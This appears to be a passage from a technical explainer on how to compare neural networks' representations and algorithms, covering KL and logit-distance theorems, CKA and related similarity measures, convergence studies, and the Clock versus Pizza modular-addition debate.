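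Other neighbours differed between networks. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their final vectors was only 0.55.

This pair shows that two networks trained the same way can have nearly equal losses but dissimilar representations. The KL divergence between them was about 1.13 nats, almost as large as their losses, so the pair is not an example of the KL theorem. Because their predictions were far apart, it is less surprising that their representations were too.

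The two-dimensional vectors also limit what the result can show about language models. Ten clusters arranged around a point in a plane each have only two neighbours, so different training runs can easily settle on different orders. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a cluster can be close to many others, and training runs may be less likely to settle on different arrangements.

### Distances that count unlikely tokens

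KL divergence misses the rearrangement because it weights each token's difference in log-probability by the token's probability. Suppose model A gives a token a probability of one in a million and model B gives it one in a hundred million. The token adds less than 0.000005 nats to the divergence from A to B. But its log-probability differs by 4.6 nats, the same as the difference between probabilities of 50% and 0.5%. In the proof of the linear theorem, each log-probability supplies an equation for the final vector, however unlikely the token is.

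Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose a measure that compares log-probabilities directly, the log-likelihood variance distance. Its main part is

max over y of SD_x [ ln p_A(y | x) / s_A(y) − ln p_B(y | x) / s_B(y) ]

where SD_x is the standard deviation over texts. The scaling factor s(y) is the standard deviation of the token's log-probability relative to the reference token. The full definition also includes the reference token itself, repeats the calculation with the roles of texts and tokens exchanged, and adds small terms that make it a proper mathematical distance.

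If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. Dissimilarity is measured from 0 to 1, after a linear transformation by the output vectors, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d). With two dimensions, this threshold is 0.25, and the distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55. With 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is about 0.00012, and separately trained language models are unlikely to be that close.

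The 2026 paper uses a simpler measure, the logit distance. For each text, it lists the logits of all tokens and shifts them so that their mean is zero, which doesn't affect the probabilities. If u_A(x) and u_B(x) are the resulting lists, the squared distance is

D² = average over x of ‖u_A(x) − u_B(x)‖²

In the four-token example, the logit distance for the "fox" text is √3 times the length of the output vectors. The distance grows from 5.2 to 52 while the KL divergence falls from 0.97 to 0.0007.

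A small logit distance guarantees a nearly linear relation between the final vectors:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (d × μ)

Here μ is the variance of the logits in the direction where they vary least, among the d directions the model uses. A difference between the models matters more when it is large relative to this variance. For a model with 1,000 dimensions and μ = 2, a squared distance of 200 would guarantee a correlation of at least 0.9. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that distance allows a typical difference of only about 0.06 per logit. The paper also proves a similar bound for a second measure of dissimilarity, which is zero exactly when the two models make the same predictions.

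Closeness in KL divergence does limit the logit distance if neither model ever gives a token a probability below some floor τ (less than one third):

D² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL

Dividing by τ makes this limit very weak. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a floor of one in a hundred million and a KL divergence of only 0.001 nats, the formula allows a typical difference of 52 nats per logit, more than the floor alone would permit. Nielsen and colleagues show that no proof could improve the dependence on τ by much.

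They tested the practical consequences with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. One experiment used pictures of birds, each labelled with one of 33 classes and one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. Each teacher learned both labels, but its students learned only from its class predictions. The table shows averages over 25 students for each method, five from each of five teachers. Attribute accuracy is how often a linear classifier can identify the attribute from the final vectors.

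| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Chance is about 3% for the attributes. The students trained on KL divergence therefore classified the birds slightly better than their teachers but kept almost none of the linearly readable information about attributes. Someone who compared only class accuracy would miss this difference.

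The experiment is less clear about KL divergence itself, because the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize that divergence. Some of the difference in attribute accuracy may therefore come from how well each method trained.

The logit distance counts every token equally, including thousands that are implausible in a given text. If the logits for those tokens are mostly noise, two models could have a large logit distance without differing in any useful way.

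### From the theorems to real language models

Several conditions limit what these results imply about a tie between two architectures. The linear theorem requires the models to have the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions in their final vectors. Two models that both meet the diversity condition can make identical predictions everywhere only if they satisfy the second requirement, because each model's predictions determine its number of dimensions, d. In a table of a model's log-probabilities relative to the reference token, with a row for each text and a column for each token, the rank (the number of independent directions) equals d. Models with different numbers of dimensions could still make similar predictions, and the 2026 paper includes a first result on canonical correlations for that case.

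The theorems cover only the final layer, which is a more serious limitation. The final vector is closely tied to the predictions, since the proof recovers it from log-probabilities by a linear calculation. If two models' final vectors match, we therefore learn little beyond the fact that their predictions match, and we do not learn how the earlier layers produced those vectors. For example, a recurrent network and its unrolled copy have identical final vectors, and so do the two ways of computing linear attention. According to Nielsen and colleagues, extending the theory to earlier layers would first require similar theorems about intermediate representations, which remain an open problem.

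When a Transformer and a fixed-state model both retrieve a name correctly, their final vectors can match even though they retrieved it in different ways. The earlier layers are therefore more useful for comparing how the two architectures retrieve information.

The negative results also depend on certain conditions. The construction with permuted clusters requires almost certain predictions, whereas the next word in ordinary text is usually hard to predict. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's comparison, the softmax model's loss of 2.39 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% for the correct token. At that level, several tokens have substantial probabilities, and swapping the second and third choices would noticeably raise the KL divergence.

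The corollary about the loss is even further from normal practice. Nearly every long context in a finite training corpus occurs only once, so only one next token follows it in the corpus. A model that memorized the corpus could in principle bring its training loss close to zero, but memorization would not give it a low validation loss, because new text remains unpredictable.

The problem remains even when a dozen words are plausible, because tens of thousands of others have tiny probabilities, and KL divergence is almost insensitive to how the model ranks them. But a token that is implausible in one text is often plausible in another, where a wrong probability would raise the divergence substantially. A language model's final vectors might therefore allow less rearrangement than the construction suggests. Neither paper works out how much they allow, and the 2026 experiments used only synthetic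 data and images.

The theorems also describe which pairs of models can exist, not which pairs training is likely to produce. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane, using 20 random seeds at each of five widths. The wider networks were closer to one another in log-likelihood variance distance and had more similar representations. Other researchers have found that separately trained networks often have similar representations, even though a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee this. The 2026 paper suggests that the early phase of training may be one cause of the similarity.

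## Measuring whether two models' representations match

If two models made identical predictions, their final-layer vectors would match up to a linear transformation, but we would still know little about their earlier layers. To compare those layers, researchers give both networks the same inputs and record the activations. With n inputs, a layer of p units in one network produces a table X with n rows and p columns, and a layer in the other network produces a second table, Y. A similarity measure reduces the two tables to one number.

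### Which differences to ignore

Two such tables almost never match entry by entry, even for two runs of the same recipe. Unit 1 in one network has no special connection to unit 1 in the other, so a useful measure has to ignore how the units are numbered. It is less clear what else the measure should ignore. As with the final vectors, multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. This seems a good reason to ignore all invertible linear transformations.

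Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue against ignoring all invertible linear transformations in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They recommend ignoring only rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale. Networks with different seeds tend to share their largest principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), so the relative sizes of the components are part of what the networks have in common. A measure that ignores those sizes gives the same score to networks that match only in their largest components and networks that match only in their smallest. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also cautions that batch normalization, a common rescaling step, is an invertible linear transformation that changes a network's behaviour.

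Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same score to every layer with at least as many independent units as there are inputs. Comparing layers of 4,096 units with such a measure therefore requires far more than 4,096 inputs.

### CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance

All three measures start by subtracting each column's mean.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then repeats this with sums uncorrelated with those already found. The score is the average of these correlations, from 0 to 1. Invertible linear transformations of X or Y do not change the score, because the weights can undo them. To reduce the influence of minor directions, SVCCA discards those with the least variance before applying CCA, while PWCCA gives more weight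 in the average to directions that account for more of the activations.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations between inputs. The table XX^T contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which shows how similar the first network makes them. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between this table and YY^T, and it simplifies to

CKA = ‖Y^T X‖² / (‖X^T X‖ × ‖Y^T Y‖)

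where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is blind to rotations and overall scale. It also weights directions by their variance, so it is nearly blind to differences in directions where the activations vary little.

Procrustes distance measures what remains after rotating one table to fit the other as closely as possible. If both tables first have their overall size scaled to 1, the squared distance is

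d = 2 − 2‖X^T Y‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. It runs from 0 to 2, with 0 for a perfect match, and is blind to rotations and (because of the scaling) overall size.

A small example shows how the measures differ. On four inputs, a network's first unit has activations 1, 1, −1, −1 and its second has 1, −1, 1, −1. The second network is the same, except that its second unit's activations are three times as large. The diagonal entries are then 4 and 12 for Y^T X, 4 and 4 for X^T X, and 4 and 36 for Y^T Y, and all other entries are zero:

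CKA = (4² + 12²) / (√(4² + 4²) × √(4² + 36²)) = 160 / 204.9 = 0.78

In both networks of another pair, the first unit's values are five times as large as before. The second unit's values are 1, −1, 1, −1 in one network and 1, −1, −1, 1 in the other, so they are uncorrelated. The table compares the results.

| Difference between the networks | CCA | CKA | Procrustes distance (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
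| A rotation, or all activations doubled | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One unit three times as large | 1 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated activations in the weaker unit | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.08 |

If the weaker unit held the information that a model needs for its answer, CKA would still indicate an almost perfect match. CKA can also be too low. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that rescaled, duplicated or redundant features can keep CKA from being close to 1 even when two networks compute the same function.

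### Testing the measures

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether the measures could identify corresponding layers in networks that differed only in their random seed. They trained ten image networks and used each measure to find the most similar layer in every other network for each layer. The most similar layer was the corresponding one 99.3% of the time with CKA, and 1.4% to 15.1% of the time with the CCA-type measures. All the measures passed the test on Transformers.

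A measure also has to detect damage to a representation. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early Transformer, starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detectable once the layer's distance from the intact version exceeded the distance between models trained from two different seeds. They also trained a linear classifier to predict a sentence's sentiment from the activations. Before the deletions, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for chance.

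| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

PWCCA detected the damage soonest but failed in another way. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two networks trained from different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Procrustes distance was a reasonable compromise between the two measures.

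Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested how well each measure separates known families of models. They used 35 vision models, all trained on the same image collection, ImageNet-1k. Models in the same family had the same type of architecture, such as a convolutional network or a Transformer, and the same type of training, with or without labels. The separation score is

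d′ = (mean similarity within families − mean similarity between families) / √(average of the two variances)

| Measure | What it compares or allows | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | Distances between inputs | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Dot products between inputs | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Pairing of individual units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | Any linear map from one model to the other | 2.09 |
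| PWCCA | Linear maps of both models, weighted | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Linear maps of both models, after discarding minor directions | 1.02 |

The more freely a measure can transform the activations to make them fit, the worse it separates the families. CCA-type measures do poorly because they match any directions the two models share without accounting for how each model arranges the inputs in space, which is where the families differ most. Combining all the measures raised d′ to 12.42, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the others because the combination strengthens links between models that are close neighbours, which probably sharpens the clusters.

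A high d′ means that a measure is good at detecting how a model was made, not that the differences it detects matter for what the model can do. The low d′ of the CCA-type measures may partly reflect a real similarity between model families, if different families make the same information available to a linear classifier. Wu and colleagues leave this question open.

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) show that similarity depends on the transformations a measure allows. Two representations that differ when a measure allows only rotations may be identical when it allows more flexible maps. They also prove that if two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, they contain the same information about any task derived from it. The reverse is false, because two models can keep everything a task needs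 and discard different irrelevant details. A low similarity score therefore doesn't show that either model lacks information the task requires.

### Low-rank training at similar perplexity

*Beyond Perplexity* applies several such measures to language models with similar losses. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell trained Llama-style Transformers with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters in six ways. One was ordinary, full-rank training, and the other five save memory by using low-rank matrices, which are products of two thinner matrices. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has about 1.05 million entries, but at rank 256 its two factors together have about 524,000.

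GaLore and Fira change only the optimizer, so their models have the same architecture as the full-rank model. CoLA and SLTrain change how the layers are built. ReLoRA trains small low-rank additions and periodically merges them into the weights. The table shows the results at 350 million parameters, with the mean of the 11 published task scores in the last column.

| Method | What it changes | Perplexity | Mean task score |
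|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank | – | 19.43 | 42.0 |
| GaLore | Optimizer | 19.87 | 41.7 |
| Fira | Optimizer | 17.40 | 42.8 |
| CoLA | Architecture | 19.58 | 43.4 |
| SLTrain | Architecture | 20.64 | 42.8 |
| ReLoRA | Low-rank additions | 29.99 | 39.2 |

The CoLA and full-rank models differed by 0.008 nats in loss. Yet on ReCoRD, a reading comprehension test, the CoLA model scored 55.5 and the full-rank model 45.4, a gap about 14 times its sampling error. Their average scores across the other ten tasks differed by less than a point.

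The researchers calculated 16 measures of four kinds: how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights, what happens between two sets of weights, how many directions the weights use, and how closely the activations match those of the full-rank model. For the second kind, they moved in a straight line from the weights θ_A of one model to the weights θ_B of another and measured the loss along the way:

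barrier = max over β of L((1 − β)θ_A + βθ_B) − ½ [L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

A barrier near zero means the two models lie in the same low-loss region. The barriers between models trained by different methods were about 2 to 8 nats at every size and grew during training, while those between successive checkpoints of the same method shrank. The comparison between methods excluded CoLA because its layers have a nonlinear step between the two factors, so they don't correspond to a single full matrix.

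The paper concludes that each method ends in its own region of weight space, but models in different regions can still compute the same function. For example, renumbering a network's hidden units leaves its outputs unchanged, yet averaging the weights of the original and the renumbered copy mixes unrelated units and can produce a large loss barrier.

The activations also moved away from those of the full-rank model, mostly in the later layers and more so as training went on. This happened with Fira too, although it has the same architecture as the full-rank model. CoLA's activations had a cosine similarity of about zero with the full-rank model's at every layer. But cosine similarity matches units by number, so renumbering the units could also bring it close to zero. The CKA results are better evidence, because CKA doesn't depend on the numbering. For both Fira and CoLA, CKA was lowest in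 the middle layers and fell further late in training.

Similar activations did not mean similar perplexity. According to the detailed results, ReLoRA matched the full-rank model's activations most closely (GaLore did, according to the abstract), but its perplexity was by far the worst. Fira had the best perplexity, but its activations, along with CoLA's, were the furthest from the full-rank model's when averaged over layers. In the last layer, Fira was much closer to the full-rank model, so comparing only last layers would have missed most of the difference.

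To test whether these measures help predict task scores, the researchers fitted a linear regression to 90 checkpoints, five from each method at each size. They left out one model size at a time and predicted its scores from the other two. As mentioned earlier, adding eight of the other measures to validation loss raised the correlation from 0.873 to 0.913. The eight alone reached only 0.498. When the researchers left out one method at a time instead, adding the eight measures raised the correlation from 0.864 to 0.895.

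The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers used the held-out size when choosing the eight measures. They chose these measures because each correlated with task scores in the same direction at all three sizes. One of the correlations is puzzling, since higher CKA with the full-rank model went with lower task scores. This may be because CKA falls during training while task scores rise.

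### Evidence that representations converge

The representations of separately trained networks often look alike. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two flaws in the evidence. First, CKA and similar measures give unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the ratio of units to inputs. For example, two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of independent random numbers have a CKA of about 0.5. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which favours deep models because they have more pairs of layers.

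Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its rows no longer correspond to the other model's, and repeating the whole calculation many times. If c is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

(observed score − c) / (1 − c), or zero if this is negative

With a threshold of 0.5, the correction changes a raw score of 0.8 to 0.6. After correction, the trend towards convergence in vision and language models largely disappeared for CKA and other measures that compare all inputs at once. It remained for mutual nearest neighbours, which measures how many of an input's k closest neighbours are the same in both models. The distances to those neighbours did not converge.

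*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) interprets this differently. The nearest-neighbour measure differs from CKA in two ways: it is local, and it records only which inputs are close, not how close. To separate these differences, the paper uses a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but still ignores distances. It finds the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs in each model, then counts the links the two models share. This measure also showed convergence after correction. When the shared links also had to match in length, the trend weakened for both local and global measures. As models become more capable, their agreement on which inputs belong together therefore increases much more than their agreement on how far apart those inputs are.

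In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the influence of architecture and training data on the representations of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. They mostly used a nearest-neighbour measure of similarity on each model's last hidden layer. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more similar its representations were to those of the best model.

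On materials like those seen in training, shared data mattered more than shared architecture. For example, eSEN models trained on the OMat24 dataset were more similar to models with a different architecture, EquiformerV2, trained on the same dataset than to eSEN models trained on different data. Wu and colleagues found that architecture clearly affected the representations of vision models, but this doesn't contradict the result because all their models had the same training data.

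*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) also found that the representations of recurrent networks trained on the same three simple tasks clustered by architecture, whether compared with SVCCA or CKA.

### Similar representations, different reasoning

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that language models can have similar representations but reason differently. They tested 16 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. For the 14 smallest models, they calculated the CKA of every pair. CKA was higher on problems that at most four of the 14 solved (0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830). One might expect the reverse if similar representations reflected a shared way of solving problems. Pairs that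 gave different answers also had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

Usama and Chang then split each model's layers at the point where a linear classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models process inputs similarly but reach answers differently.

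The evidence for this conclusion is mixed:

- The difficulty result varies by subject. The gap between hard and easy problems was 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for common sense, but −0.122 in mathematics. The plain average of the four is only 0.02.
- The study doesn't correct CKA for its positive baseline. Each difficulty group contained just over 200 problems, far fewer than the number of units in a layer. Untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, higher than the 0.612 between trained models, so a high score isn't good evidence that two models learned the same thing.
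- The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point.
- Late layers prepare scores for a particular vocabulary, and the model families use different tokenizers. This could lower their similarity even if the models reasoned in the same way.

The study gives good reason not to treat a high CKA as evidence of shared reasoning. It gives much weaker evidence that the models reason differently, because showing that would require intervening on their internals. All 16 models are Transformers, so the results don't show how a fixed-state model would compare.

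### The choice of inputs

A similarity score compares two networks on a particular set of inputs, and a different set can reverse the conclusion. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested models on molecules very unlike the materials most of them had trained on, the models clustered by architecture instead of by training data. Nearly all of them performed poorly on these molecules, and their representations lacked much of the information needed to tell the molecules apart.

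Xu and Kanan (2026) demonstrate the effect with colours in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*. They took 93 representations from 12 vision models and measured how differently each pair arranged nine colours. With nine evenly spaced hues from a published experiment, the median distance between representations was 0.555. With nine colours chosen to avoid such symmetry, the median fell to 0.101 for the same models and layers.

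The even spacing helps explain this, because nine points spaced evenly around a circle have 36 pairwise distances but only four different values, so tiny irregularities determine which of the tied distances ranks higher. Xu and Kanan also split the units of each representation into two halves and tried to match the colours between the halves using only the distances. The matching failed badly for 75% of the representations with the evenly spaced hues, compared with 2% with the other set. Much of the apparent difference between models was therefore due to instability within each model.

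The choice of inputs can also hide a difference between models. Softmax attention and fixed-state memory differ most when a model has to retrieve something from far back in the text, but only 1.7% of the tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's web text were recall tokens. If a researcher calculated CKA on a random sample of those tokens, 3.4% of the pairs of inputs would include a recall token (1 − 0.983²). The two architectures could represent recall tokens in completely different ways and still have a high score. A separate comparison on recall tokens would reveal this, provided that it included enough of them and that no text exceeded either model's training length.

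### Two seeds as the baseline

Like a count of disagreements, a similarity score needs a baseline from two seeds of each architecture, to establish how high a score to expect from models with the same design. If a Transformer and a fixed-state model have a CKA of 0.80, the architecture explains almost none of the difference when two seeds score 0.82, but most of it when they score 0.97. Shuffling the inputs gives the score to expect from unrelated representations.

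For similarity scores, the seed runs also have to match the main comparison in the number of units and the method for choosing layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks have more similar representations across seeds, so the number of units can affect the score. *Beyond Perplexity* has only one run per method and size, so it can't show how much of the difference in activations comes from the training method and how much would appear between two runs of full-rank training.

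If the similarity score between two architectures falls within the range of scores between networks that differ only in their seed, then changing the architecture altered the representation no more than changing the seed did, as far as the measure can detect. This doesn't show that the two representations are the same, because networks that differ only in their seed can perform very differently on inputs unlike their training data, as Ding and colleagues note.

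## Testing whether two models use the same algorithm

A similarity score compares two networks' activations, but not the steps that produce them or how later layers use them. Testing whether two models use the same algorithm requires a definition of "the same steps", and computer scientists haven't agreed on one even for ordinary programs, where every instruction is visible.

### Levels of description

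Under the loosest definition, two programs share an algorithm if they give the same output for every input. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) gives an example of why this is too loose. A fast method for connecting every point in a network with the lowest total link weight would count as the same algorithm as an exhaustive search through all the possibilities. Under the strictest definition, two programs share an algorithm only if their code is identical, so changing a variable's name would create a new algorithm.

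*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats an algorithm as a group of programs that are essentially the same. It counts Quicksort and Mergesort as different algorithms, even though both sort lists. But *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008), which shares its title with the 2025 paper, argues that no precise rule can draw these boundaries correctly.

Blass and colleagues use the example of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One version replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller. It goes from 48 and 18 to 18 and 12, then to 12 and 6, and stops because 6 divides 12. Another version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes four subtractions. Someone who counts a division as one step could call these different algorithms, but the difference disappears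 on a simple machine that divides by repeated subtraction. Blass and colleagues also describe pairs of quite different algorithms connected by a chain of changes so small that it is hard to say where one becomes the other. The 2025 paper proposes measuring a distance between programs instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

Researchers who study neural networks usually choose the level of description first. They write down a short list of steps, match parts of the network to those steps, and test whether changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step.

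Suppose two models are given a text saying that Ana was born in 1950 and Ben in 1962, and the proposed algorithm is "find the entry for this name, then output its year". A researcher could swap the two stored years inside each model and ask when Ana was born. If the description is right, both models should answer 1962. In a softmax attention layer, the researcher would swap two value vectors. In a linear attention layer that stores values v_1 and v_2 under perpendicular keys k_1 and k_2 of length 1, adding (k_1 − k_2)(v_2 − v_1)^T to the memory matrix has the same effect. Two models that pass this test use the same algorithm at this level, even though one compares the query with every key and the other reads a compressed matrix.

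### Clock and Pizza

The best-studied dispute over whether two networks use the same algorithm concerns a small arithmetic task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and output the remainder after division by 59. One network had a single layer with standard attention. The other was similar but gave each token the same attention weight whatever the input. Both reached perfect accuracy, so they gave the same answer to every question.

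Both networks learned to place the numbers on circles. On one such circle, the number a becomes the point

E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/59

where k is a whole number that determines the order of the numbers around the circle. Each network uses several circles with different values of k.

Zhong and colleagues describe two procedures for getting from these points to the answer. The Clock procedure adds angles, much as moving a clock's hand three hours on from 10 brings it to 1:

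1. Place a and b on the circle, at the angles wa and wb.
2. Multiply their coordinates to get the point at the angle w(a + b), using cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) for its first coordinate and cos(wa)sin(wb) + sin(wa)cos(wb) for its second.
3. Take the dot product of this point with the point for each candidate answer c. The result is the logit, Q_Clock = cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

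The Pizza procedure works inside the circle and doesn't multiply the inputs:

1. Place a and b on the circle as before.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint is cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)), so all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre.
3. Double the angle of the midpoint, using the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
4. Take the dot product with the point for each c, which gives Q_Pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

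The Pizza logit has an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. For example, 10 + 10 and 54 + 25 both have the answer 20. On the circle with k = 1, the Clock gives this answer a logit of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 1 in the first case but only 0.03 in the second, because 54 and 25 are almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre.

Using several circles reduces this problem because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the standard network still scored 100%.

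### Telling the two procedures apart

The formulas suggested two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two inputs:

s = average over (a, b, c) of the cosine similarity between ∂Q_abc/∂E_a and ∂Q_abc/∂E_b

The Pizza depends only on the sum of the two points, so moving either has the same effect and s is 1. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is, so s is lower.

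Distance irrelevance is based on the logits of the correct answers. It compares their spread among pairs with the same difference a − b with their spread over all pairs:

q = (average over d of the standard deviation among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation over all pairs)

In a perfect Pizza, pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so q is 0. In a Clock, the correct logits don't depend on the difference, so q is closer to 1.

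| Network | Accuracy | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 100% | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Standard attention | 100% | 33.36% | 0.85 |

Distance irrelevance can be computed from the networks' outputs alone, so the full logits showed a difference that accuracy did not. These networks are therefore not an example of identical outputs with different hidden units. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

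Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed standard attention weights with constant ones. As the share of standard attention rose, the networks switched from the Pizza pattern to the Clock pattern, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks near the boundary may use both procedures, on different circles, so this is a neural-network version of the chain of small changes that Blass and colleagues describe.

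The two procedures don't cover everything networks learn on this task. Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyze.

### The case for a single algorithm

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping groups, argue that the networks have more in common than this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares what the networks learn to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, 10 is the only number in that range that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13. Each remainder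 narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number.

This exact method isn't available for 59, which is prime. But a neuron that responds to one frequency still picts out numbers that are neighbours on that frequency's circle. Each frequency leaves many candidates, and combining several narrows them to one. With four random frequencies, the paper's formula gives at least a 50% chance that the correct logit exceeds every other by more than a tenth of the correct logit's value.

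McCracken and colleagues call this an abstract algorithm, a template that different networks can implement in different ways. They compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a network of links level by level and is the same method whether the program stores the places to visit in a queue or a linked list. They explicitly allow the circuits that implement the template to be as different as the Clock and the Pizza, so their conclusion is compatible with the earlier one.

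In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the standard network uses the Clock at all. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. These inputs would form a ring if attention had already added the angles, because only a + b would matter, and a filled disc if it had averaged the points. In both networks the inputs formed a disc, and two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance.

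The paper also includes a theorem about neurons whose input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b:

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

If the phases φ_L and φ_R are equal in every neuron, the inputs form a disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Under the theorem's assumptions, the inputs can't form the Clock's ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four types and found that phases were mostly close to equal in both kinds of Transformer. On a measure of the distance between distributions, the two kinds were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while both were 0.17 to 0.21 away from a network without attention that received the two numbers' vectors side by side and formed a torus.

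McCracken and colleagues found support for this view by replacing the first-layer neurons of trained networks with fitted waves in a and b. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings, including in networks with standard attention. Those networks therefore don't need the Clock's multiplication in their first-layer neurons to get the right answers.

But the two kinds of Transformer do differ. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity for every combination of inputs and outputs, the distributions for the two kinds overlapped but were clearly different, with a distance of 0.78 between them. They also found a few neurons in the standard networks that respond directly to a + b, as the Clock would require. These neurons add little to the variance of the inputs, but they could still affect the logits.

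Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper requires to match:

| Source | What has to match | Same algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The pattern of the logits and the response to small changes in the inputs | No |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | The shape of the representations, and the overall map from pairs of numbers to their sum | Yes |
| McCracken and colleagues | The template of combining several frequencies to isolate the answer | Yes |

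The networks can share a template and still differ in their logits, so both sides can be right about how similar they are. But one side says the standard network mainly uses the Clock and the other says the Clock doesn't occur in practice, and these claims about particular networks can't both be true. The disc and the replacement experiment are good evidence against the Clock. The gradient results are evidence that "the same as the Pizza" isn't quite right either.

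Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also use a very broad criterion. They count even the network that forms a torus as a variant of the same solution, because all four types turn a pair of points on circles into a point for the sum. That map is modular addition itself, so any network that solves the task with circular representations will compute it. Finding that networks are the same at this level therefore adds little to knowing that they are equally accurate.

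### Where hybrid language models retrieve information

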